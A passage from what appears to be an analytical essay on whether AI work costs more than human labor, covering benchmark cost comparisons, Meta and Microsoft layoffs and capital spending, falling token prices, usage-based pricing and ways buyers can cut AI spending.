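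| Work and AI system | AI cost | Human cost | Success rate | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks, GPT-4o, one attempt | $402 | $361 | 12.5% | Writing instructions, serious errors |
| Professional tasks, GPT-5, one attempt | $307 | $361 | 39.0% | Writing instructions, serious errors |
| Sixteen office and design tasks, four agent set-ups | $4–$10 per $100 of human work | $100 | Lower quality than people | Correcting poor or invented results |
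| Freelance projects, Fable 5, one attempt | Up to $683 | $633 | 15.8% | The client's review |
| Freelance projects, Opus 4.8, one attempt | Up to $630 | $633 | 8.3% | The client's review |
| Two-hour software tasks, GPT-5, budget for its best performance | $240 | $240 | 50% | Review, redoing failed tasks |
| One- to two-hour software tasks, GPT-5, successful runs | $1.29 | $120–$240 | Successes only | Failed runs, review |
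| New AI training method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | Thousands of dollars | Unknown | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Human researchers' experiments |

GPT-4o's result on professional tasks clearly supports the headline, but companies now have much better models. Fable 5's result on freelance projects supports it only if a run and its review cost more than $100 on average and the client tried every kind of project. GPT-5's result on two-hour software tasks would also support it, because a company would have to pay for review and failures on top of the $240, but the runs probably cost less than that.

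GPT-5's result on professional tasks contradicts the headline, even when the cost of review and redone work is included. The sixteen-task study and METR's individual runs also contradict it by a wide margin, though checking and repairs would reduce that margin. Opus 4.8's result is too close to show whether AI or human workers cost less, and the research tests include no human cost for comparison.

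These results don't fit well with Fortune's explanation that AI is expensive because providers pay a lot for hardware and energy. On professional tasks, GPT-4o cost 7 cents a run but was more expensive than a person, while GPT-5 cost 76 cents a run but was cheaper than a person.

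## AI spending and layoffs at the same companies

Fortune's article opened with layoffs at Meta and buyouts at Microsoft, then argued that AI costs technology companies more than their employees do. Both can be true, because a company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI can't do those jobs. They seem to contradict each other because a company that found people cheaper would have little reason to lay them off, and Keith Lee, the finance professor whom Rogelberg interviewed, also saw a discrepancy.

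### Two reasons to cut jobs

A company may lay people off because AI can do their work for less, or because it wants to spend their salaries on AI, whether or not that AI does their work.

Suppose a company employs 150 people at $400,000 each and spends $40 million a year on compute, for a total of $100 million. If AI can do the work of 25 employees for $2 million, the company can dismiss them and lower its total costs to $92 million. Suppose instead that AI can't do their work, but the company wants another $10 million of compute to train a new model and its board won't raise the total budget. The company dismisses 25 people to pay for the compute. Its costs stay at $100 million, and their work either goes to colleagues or doesn't get done.

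Outsiders see 25 layoffs and a larger AI bill in both cases, but AI is cheaper than a person for the same work only in the replacement case. In the budget case, the company expects more from the extra compute than from the people it dismissed. Expensive compute makes this kind of layoff more likely, because the company has to save more to pay for the compute. Fortune's two observations are therefore compatible.

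### The cuts at Meta and Microsoft

In April 2026, Meta told staff that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, on 20 May and would not fill 6,000 open positions. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, wrote in a memo that the cuts would help Meta run more efficiently and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making". OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo.

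Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff at a meeting a week later that Meta had two major costs, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that investing more in one left less for the other. He added that getting staff to work more efficiently with AI was "not the thing that's driving layoffs", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity*.

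Zuckerberg had also claimed publicly that AI coding tools had raised output per engineer by 30% since early 2025, so replacement by AI may have played some part in the layoffs. But he had little to gain by denying that it did. Staff would hardly have felt better about losing their jobs to pay for chips, and investors would probably have welcomed news that AI could do their work.

Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 at the end of June. That number still included the roughly 8,000 people it was laying off. Without them, the company had about 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than six months earlier.

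Microsoft has relied more on voluntary departures. In the spring, it offered early retirement to about 8,750 long-serving US employees, and about 2,625 accepted, according to a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*. Rogelberg called this the largest buyout the company had ever offered. In October, Microsoft announced a much larger one for about 60,000 people, or 27% of its staff. Between the two offers, it cut about 4,800 jobs, and most of the recent cuts were in the struggling Xbox business, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*.

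Microsoft expects fewer than 5% of the 60,000 employees offered buyouts, or under 3,000 people, to accept. The offer covers staff in human resources, finance, Xbox and the AI assistant Copilot, but not security teams or some data center and sales employees, according to John (2026), in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*. Keeping the people who build and sell computing capacity is consistent with a shift of money toward infrastructure, but it does not show that AI can do the other jobs.

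Some of the cuts may also have little to do with AI. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that Microsoft grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024, and kept hiring while it laid people off. It still had 223,000 in June 2026. Its operating income rose 21% to $155.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended that month, so it was not short of money.

Rogelberg also cited Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job cuts at technology companies. By mid-June, it had counted more than 118,000 layoffs in 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The count includes layoffs for any reason, so it doesn't show how many AI caused. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January and Oracle cut up to 30,000 in March, according to The Next Web. Together with Meta's 8,000, those cuts could account for nearly half of the total.

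### What the capital expenditure pays for

Capital expenditure is spending on things a company will use for years, such as data centers and chips. The company deducts their cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, rather than all at once when it pays for them. A $60,000 server that lasts six years lowers profit by $10,000 a year. An employee's salary usually lowers profit by the full amount in the year the company pays it.

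When spending grows quickly, capital expenditure far exceeds depreciation. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $30.1 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization. Comparing a year's capital expenditure with a year's pay therefore overstates how much computing reduces that year's profit. Depreciation will keep rising, though, as the new equipment goes into use.

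Fortune took its figure for the industry from Morgan Stanley, which put capital expenditure for 2026 at $740 billion, up 69%. That implies about $438 billion in 2025. Rogelberg wrote that companies had announced the money "this year so far", which readers could easily mistake for money already spent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had together spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the full year come close to Morgan Stanley's number:

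| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Broader estimates are higher. S&P Global's Visible Alpha research unit expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

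Rogelberg also wrote that AI spending "may reach $5.2 trillion by 2030", citing the consulting firm McKinsey. This is McKinsey's projection of total investment in AI data centers from 2025 to 2030, and it may be too low. Visible Alpha's figures for 2025 to 2027 add up to $2.4 trillion, and if spending then stayed at $1.2 trillion a year, the total would reach $6 trillion by the end of 2030. That would be below the $7.9 trillion in McKinsey's faster scenario. The comparison is rough because Visible Alpha's figures are for technology infrastructure, which includes some equipment that isn't for AI.

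Most of this money does not go toward replacing these companies' own staff. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion third-quarter capital expenditure on AWS, its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

If a bank rents Amazon's chips to automate its paperwork, the cost of replacing the bank's clerks appears in its cloud bill. Adding the cost of Amazon's data centers would count the same computing twice. It also doesn't make sense to compare the cost of those data centers with the pay of Amazon's employees, who don't process the bank's paperwork. To calculate what Amazon spends to replace its own staff, we would need to know how much of its computing it uses for their work, which we can't determine from its capital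 expenditure.

Meta is a different case because it gets 98% of its revenue from advertising. It uses its computing mainly for its own products, including its apps and Muse AI models. But the 8,000 employees could not have chosen by hand which advertisements to show billions of people.

### How much Meta's layoffs save

The layoffs would save Meta $3.2 billion a year if each of the 8,000 employees cost it $400,000 a year. That is 2.3% of $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's planned range for capital expenditure in 2026.

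The average Meta employee probably costs more than $400,000 a year. The company recorded $13.7 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, or about $355,000 per employee per year before salary. A few very large awards may raise this average well above what most of the dismissed employees received, so the table shows a range.

| Cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 layoffs | Share of capital expenditure | Saving including 6,000 unfilled jobs | Share of capital expenditure |
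|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% | $4.2 billion | 3.0% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% | $5.6 billion | 4.0% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.4% | $8.4 billion | 6.0% |

The saving in 2026 is much smaller. If the employees left the payroll halfway through the year, Meta would avoid $1.6 billion of pay at $400,000 each, but it recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs, leaving a saving of about $0.4 billion.

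Meta could not have paid for the increase in its capital expenditure by dismissing its entire workforce. It planned to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, an increase of roughly $70 billion. If each of the 78,865 people who worked there at the start of the year cost $400,000, dismissing them all would save $31.5 billion.

Meta got more money from other sources than from the layoffs. It bought back $22.9 billion of its own shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It raised another $24.9 billion by issuing debt in the second quarter of 2026. If each layoff saves $400,000 a year, the drop in buybacks was about seven times the yearly saving from the layoffs, and the new debt was about eight times that saving.

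The layoffs make more sense as a way to protect profit than as a way to pay for data centers, and Gale's word "offset" fits that purpose better. Meta's depreciation and amortization in the second quarter was $2.0 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $8.1 billion at an annual rate. Saving $3.2 billion in pay would offset about 40% of that increase. Meta had told investors it expected operating income in 2026 to exceed the previous year's, so it had a reason to hold down any cost that reduces profit immediately.

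Meta spent more on stock for its employees as well as on machines. Stock-based pay rose 58% in the second quarter compared with a year earlier, while the number of employees fell 1%. The increase was $2.8 billion in three months, almost as much as the layoffs would save in a year if each job cut saved $400,000. Meta may have been trying to attract and keep AI specialists.

Microsoft's cuts are similarly small relative to its spending. If 3,000 people accept the October offer, about 10,400 will have left in the three rounds since the spring. At $400,000 each, employing them would cost $4.2 billion a year, or 2.5% of the $170 billion that Microsoft plans to invest in 2026.

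But budgets are under pressure. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from running a business after capital expenditure, was $62.4 billion in the year to September, according to Fitzgerald. That was 70% less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Job cuts are one of the few savings managers can make quickly, even if they cover only a small part of the spending.

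### Whether AI is reducing employment

There is little sign so far that AI has replaced workers on a large scale across the US economy. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, tests for this by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating many jobs, the occupations most open to automation should employ a shrinking share of workers.

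Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI tools were in wide use. In June 2026, the lab was still finding only a modest effect on employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. People in the occupations most exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer.

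A measure of the whole workforce can miss losses in a few occupations. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They also found that, outside manufacturing, payrolls have grown more slowly in industries that use more AI. The relationship is statistically significant, but other differences between the industries could explain part of it.

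Young workers may be losing the most. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below the level it would otherwise have reached. Companies can cause such a decline without layoffs by hiring fewer graduates.

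Counts of "AI layoffs" are harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs added up announcements in which companies gave AI as the reason and found 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The total leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, the bank used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

Companies can also blame AI for cuts that have other causes, or that they are making to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. Some of the cuts in these counts may therefore be like Meta's, where the stated reason was spending.

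The monthly numbers also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between May and October, so the counts probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements and the reasons companies choose to give.

AI spending has also created work elsewhere. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs linked to data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would not give a net gain, because the layoffs are a count of announcements and the construction figure is an estimate of employment above a trend. The construction jobs also end when the data centers open. But they show that the money a company saves on office staff can pay electricians as well as Nvidia.

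Larger job losses could still come. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). By November, the bank thought the wave of layoffs had been delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, stable employment in 2026 is weak evidence that AI can't do people's work, but his theory is hard to test before the next recession.

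### Whether AI is raising output

Wang and colleagues found that freelancers worked more efficiently when they used AI for parts of their usual process, but not when they had it do the work for them. Rogelberg's statement that there was "no clear evidence of AI improving productivity" is therefore too sweeping when applied to individual tasks.

Her statement is closer to the truth for whole workplaces. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that evidence of productivity gains at that level was still scarce in December 2026.

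One likely reason for the difference is that AI often speeds up only part of a job. If engineers spend 40% of a five-day week writing code and AI halves that time, they save one day, which the company still has to put to good use. Similarly, Zuckerberg's figure of 30% more output per engineer does not show how much of the extra output was useful to Meta.

Many businesses have also not started using AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, 25.0% of US business establishments used it and another 28.2% expected to within six months, according to Lichtenberg's December article. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using it was already above 60%.

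Rogelberg gave a lower and older adoption figure from the Federal Reserve, 18% at the end of 2025, and said adoption had grown 68% since September of that year. Some of that growth may come from a change in survey wording. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question to ask about AI in any business function, so earlier answers aren't directly comparable, and it seems likely that the Federal Reserve relied on the same survey.

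Wilkins cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't, and takes it as a sign that AI adds to the workload. But busy people may be more likely to take up AI, and the comparison of hours doesn't measure how much each group got done.

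## Whether falling AI prices will lower the bill

Keith Lee, the finance professor who blamed the high cost of AI on hardware and energy, expects this "short-term mismatch" to pass. He also said that flat subscription fees don't cover the cost of serving heavy users. According to Rogelberg, Lee thinks AI will pay off once models cost much less to run, make fewer mistakes and need less supervision, and providers charge by use. Lee said AI has to become more predictable as well as cheaper than humans.

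Parts of this forecast came true within months. Token prices fell sharply in the second half of 2026, and more providers began charging by use. Yet business spending on AI reached a new peak in October, according to records from the corporate card company Ramp analyzed in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

### Which price is falling

A company might want to know the price of a token from its current model, the price of completing a task of fixed difficulty, or the price of the newest model, and these prices don't move together.

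Providers used to leave a model's price unchanged after launch. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found only one exception among proprietary models. In 2026, prices began to move in both directions. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, records that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July, while Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December. The cost of processing the same text can also rise when the price per token does not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same standard price per token as its predecessor but split Willison's English test document into 42% more tokens and a file of Python code into 28% more.

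The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, so their figures include the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives about the same rate. In one example, reaching 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost.

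The evidence is weakest for software, where companies use agents most. In their main estimate for a coding test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 4.7-fold per year, but they had only 13 price records, and the data were also consistent with no fall at all.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of another common figure, that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold each year, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. Customers benefit from that only indirectly, since they pay for inference.

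Over the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests grew 3- to 18-fold each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) still reported that the price of Google's models tripled each year.

List prices for the top models then fell. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and their November successors cost 20% less. A task can still cost more on a newer model if it uses more tokens. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At maximum effort, the drawing cost 63 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 89 cents on the lower-priced GPT-6.2 Astra. At the two next-highest settings, the newer model cost 37% to 48% less. These are single drawings, so they only illustrate how much the number of tokens matters.

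| What the company buys | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 80% lower |
| Tokens from Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | Doubled, as scheduled |
| A fixed test score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times lower each year |
| The best test score available | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times higher each year |
| Tokens from Anthropic's Fable models | June to November 2026 | 20% lower |
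| The average token bought by Ramp's customers | March to September 2026 | 41% lower |

The last row comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which reports that the average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Part of that fall came from price cuts and part from customers choosing cheaper models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that other public indexes also fell.

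However, Rogelberg's article, which included Lee's interview, reported that AI software fees rose 20% to 37% over the year to December 2025, according to the spending management firm Tropic. Rogelberg doesn't say which products Tropic counted, or whether customers were getting more for their money. Software fees cover much more than tokens, so they can rise while tokens get cheaper. Tropic's figure predates the 2026 price cuts and is weak evidence about what companies pay now.

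### Whether hardware is the main cause

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much hardware contributed to falling prices. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. To separate the causes, they compared all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to cost. Their figures imply:

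5.3 ≈ 1.4 (hardware) × 3.2 (better models and software) × 1.15 (competition)

Lee was right that hardware is a large cost for providers. But customers have gained more from models that need less computation than from cheaper chips.

OpenAI's July price cuts fit this pattern. OpenAI lowered the price of its mid-range Terra model by 20% and of Luna by 80%. It had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to rewrite the software that runs its models, which it said reduced the cost of serving them by 20%. That would explain the cut on Terra but not the one on Luna. OpenAI must have found other savings on Luna or accepted a lower profit, probably because competitors were also selling cheap models.

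Chip makers promise much larger gains. NVIDIA's *How do I reduce my AI compute costs?* (2026) advertises a cost per token up to 35 times lower on its Blackwell Ultra chips than on the older Hopper generation, for one model. Nvidia also claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will cut token costs by up to ten times. These are a seller's best cases, and customers may not receive the savings. The same page also promises $75 million of token revenue from a $5 million Blackwell system, which the buyer can earn only by selling tokens for far more than they cost to produce.

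### How much use can grow before the bill rises

Lee's turning point relies partly on a forecast from Gartner. Rogelberg wrote that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters would fall by more than 90% over the next four years, but in its March announcement, Gartner (2026) compared 2030 with 2025, a span of five years. The forecast covers what providers spend, and Gartner expects providers to keep some of the savings.

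If the price of a token falls by a fraction d each year, the bill stays the same when use grows by:

1 ÷ (1 − d) − 1

A 90% price fall over four years is about 44% a year, so the bill rises if token use grows by more than 78% a year. If the same fall takes five years, prices drop by 37% a year, and the bill rises if use grows by more than 58% a year. The table also includes estimates from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

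| Price trend | Fall per year | Growth in use that keeps the bill level |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range models (Du) | 36% | 56% |
| 90% over five years (Gartner) | 37% | 58% |
| 90% over four years (Rogelberg) | 44% | 78% |
| Cheapest models (Du) | 47% | 88% |
| Fixed ability, five times cheaper a year | 80% | 400% |
| Fixed ability, ten times cheaper a year | 90% | 900% |

In the two fixed-ability rows, "use" means the number of tasks, because the price already accounts for changes in tokens per task. Gartner's forecast is slower because it holds model size constant, while a company can switch to a smaller model once one can do the same work. At the fixed-ability rates, prices would fall 90% in 12 to 17 months.

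Total use has grown far faster than 78% a year in some places. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports that China was using 140 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, a thousand times as many as in 2024. Even if that increase took two and a half years, use grew about sixteenfold a year. The growth started from a low base and includes new users, so it doesn't show how quickly an established customer's use grows. Tunguz also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that agents will raise token use 24-fold by 2030, or about 121% a year over four years. If prices fell by 90% in the same period, total spending would be 2.4 times as high.

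American businesses have been closer to the break-even point. Prices fell by 41% between March and September, so use would have had to grow by 69% to keep spending unchanged. Among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend most on AI, the typical firm spent $7,976 per employee in July and $7,205 in August. Ramp noted that engineers take holidays in August and that the figure covers a small group of firms. This group's spending rose again in October, when the total for all customers grew by 1.65% from September.

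Most companies spend very little on AI. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month, according to The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*. Even a tenfold increase would leave its bill under $115 per employee a month.

Token use could grow faster if agents start more work on their own. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use has so far followed the working week and fallen sharply at weekends. So a company's token use still depends largely on how much work its staff give to AI.

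### Why cheaper tokens can raise total spending

Suppose a company pays $6 each for an AI agent to do 1,000 tasks a month, a total of $6,000. If the price halves to $3, another 1,500 tasks a month, worth $4 each to the company, become worth doing. The company then pays $7,500 for 2,500 tasks, so its monthly bill rises by 25%.

Falling prices are more likely to lower the bill when the amount of work is fixed. An insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month won't receive more because tokens are cheaper, so its bill falls with the price unless it switches to a more expensive model or uses more tokens per claim. Software teams usually have a long list of features and repairs waiting, so they are more likely to spend the savings on more work.

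Gartner expects companies to use more expensive models and more tokens. It said in March that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the inference cost of each agent workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens became cheaper. If the cost of a given token falls by 37% a year until then, a workflow whose cost rises fivefold will use about fifteen times as much computing, measured at constant prices.

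That forecast is about what software companies will choose to build. It doesn't mean a job an agent does today will cost five times as much in 2028. A customer satisfied with today's results may not need the more elaborate version.

### From flat subscriptions to paying by use

Lee's point about subscriptions is well supported. Willison estimated in June that he used about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on plans that cost him $100 each. Morales (2026) reports in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could provide as much as $14,000 of use at list prices. List prices include profit, so the provider's loss is smaller than these gaps suggest. But to break even on a subscriber who used the full $14,000, OpenAI would have to run its models for less than 1.5% of the list price. Light users can make up for some of the loss.

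Agents made the problem worse. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular outside agent tool, and moved that use to pay-as-you-go billing. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of Claude Code as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

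GitHub changed its pricing for Copilot on 1 June. Until then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, which GitHub called "no longer sustainable". The business price stayed at $19 a month per seat, but each seat now includes $19 of credits, which customers spend at each model's published token rates. Companies can share credits among staff and, when the credits run out, either stop or pay for more.

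The effect on a customer's bill depends on how its staff use the tool. At Fable 5.2's prices, $19 covers two of the 100-step coding sessions priced earlier. If 100 developers each ran one such session on 21 working days a month, the company would pay about $17,900, compared with $1,900 for the seats alone. A company whose staff mostly ask short questions might pay nothing extra. GitHub eased the change by giving existing business customers $30 of credits per seat from June to August.

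Competition has slowed the move away from flat fees. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by the token, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive subscriptions, with a limit on use. Willison attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI temporarily lifted its five-hour usage limit the same month. In October, it began giving subscribers on plans of $100 or more an equal amount in credits for its programming interface, as Anthropic had just done. Consumer plans have also become cheaper. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June.

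Lee sees usage-based pricing as a step toward viable AI, but it conflicts with his condition that AI should become more predictable. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison ran six sessions worth $82.92 at list prices, and one of them accounted for $74.06. A subscriber doesn't notice such a session unless it reaches a limit, but a company paying by the token is billed for all of it.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). That would address Lee's concern more directly, because the provider would bear the cost of failed attempts. Customers would still have to check the work and agree with the provider on what counts as complete.

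### What buyers can do

The simplest way to save money is to use cheaper models for easier work. Ramp found that in April 2026 businesses paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 cents for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A company that moved half of its Opus tokens to Haiku would cut that bill by 30%. Companies still using the old GPT-4o, at $2.31, could have saved money and got a better model by switching to the much newer GPT-5.5, at $1.42.

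In early 2026, YipitData found that developers on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, were moving quickly to cheaper ones, while large companies kept buying premium models. By September, some businesses were telling Ramp they had made cheaper models their company-wide default. Frontier models' share of tokens among Ramp's customers fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%.

Using a cheaper model can reduce quality considerably. Meta's small Muse Ember model costs about 14 cents per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $3.69 for Fable 5.1. Muse Ember scores about 36 on the firm's index, while Fable 5.1 scores 53.

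Whether that matters depends mostly on who checks the work. If a review costs $20 and Fable 5.1 passes half the time, an accepted result costs ($3.69 + $20) ÷ 0.5 = $47.38, and Ember would have to pass more than 42.5% of the time to be cheaper. If an automatic test checked the work for almost nothing, Ember would need to pass only about 2% of the time. Companies should therefore try cheap models first on work that a program can check, such as extracting data in a set format, and be more careful where an employee reviews every attempt.

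Models of similar quality can also differ in price. In October, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had the same score on the index, but running the full set of tests cost $13,129 on Fable 5.1 and $2,407 on Argon. Even after Argon's price doubled, the tests would cost less than half as much on Argon as on Fable 5.1. A company would still have to test both models on its own work, since models with the same average score can perform very differently on particular tasks.

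Using open-weight models is another way to save. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models gave the best value at low and middling scores on the science test, while closed models had the highest scores. The gap at the top has since narrowed. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Moonshot promised to release the Kimi model's weights by 4 November.

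Running such a model in-house can cost more than buying tokens. The files for the earlier Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory requires about 20 H100 chips. At $3 per GPU-hour, those chips would cost about $43,800 a month, enough to buy 64 billion tokens at the September average price. Most outside companies that offered K3 when its weights came out charged the same price as Moonshot.

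Morales reported in June that firms were turning to Chinese and open models to stretch their budgets. But Ramp estimated in September that at most 3.6% of its business customers used open models, so the use of open models can't explain much of the fall in average prices among those customers.

Spending limits are easier to introduce. Uber's monthly cap of $1,500 per tool would allow an engineer with two tools to spend $36,000 a year. Willison calculated that this was about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the United States. A cap protects the budget but can stop useful work, and it doesn't make sessions more efficient. Ramp says its tool for tracking token use can cut monthly spending by 12% (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). Ramp sells the tool, but the saving is plausible for a company that has never checked which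 teams or programs are using its tokens.

### Will AI undercut labor or stay expensive?

Optimists expect AI to become cheaper than people for most work done on a computer. In an example from Epoch AI's article, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two if costs fall tenfold a year. On this view, the high costs that Toby Ord found for agents at the limit of their ability are temporary.

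The argument assumes that a model can already do the task at some price. Fable 5 completed only about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and cheaper tokens alone would not make its work on the rest acceptable. The argument also assumes that test results carry over to real work. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be less reliable elsewhere. Reviewing the output would also still cost money even if tokens were free.

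Those who expect AI to stay expensive point to scarce computing power and rising demand. Nvidia's Jensen Huang describes "two exponentials," with models becoming more complex and more people and agents using them. Gartner similarly expects basic AI to become almost free while the computing for advanced reasoning remains scarce. AI companies also need to pay for their data centers, which would require close to $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2029, according to a Gartner estimate cited by Tangermann.

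This forecast assumes that customers will keep paying for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's average price stayed near 90 cents per million tokens from June to September, while OpenAI's fell to 48 cents, so some customers were willing to pay more for Anthropic's models. But OpenAI's share of tokens was growing, and Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic's advantage was shrinking.

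The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the price of a given task and the other is about the price of the best model. The first has better support for work that AI already does acceptably. An employer with such work can probably buy the same quality for much less a year from now, and will spend more in total only if it finds more for AI to do. But a team like Catanzaro's is trying to build better models, and researchers who already want more chips than they can get would probably use cheaper computing to run more experiments.
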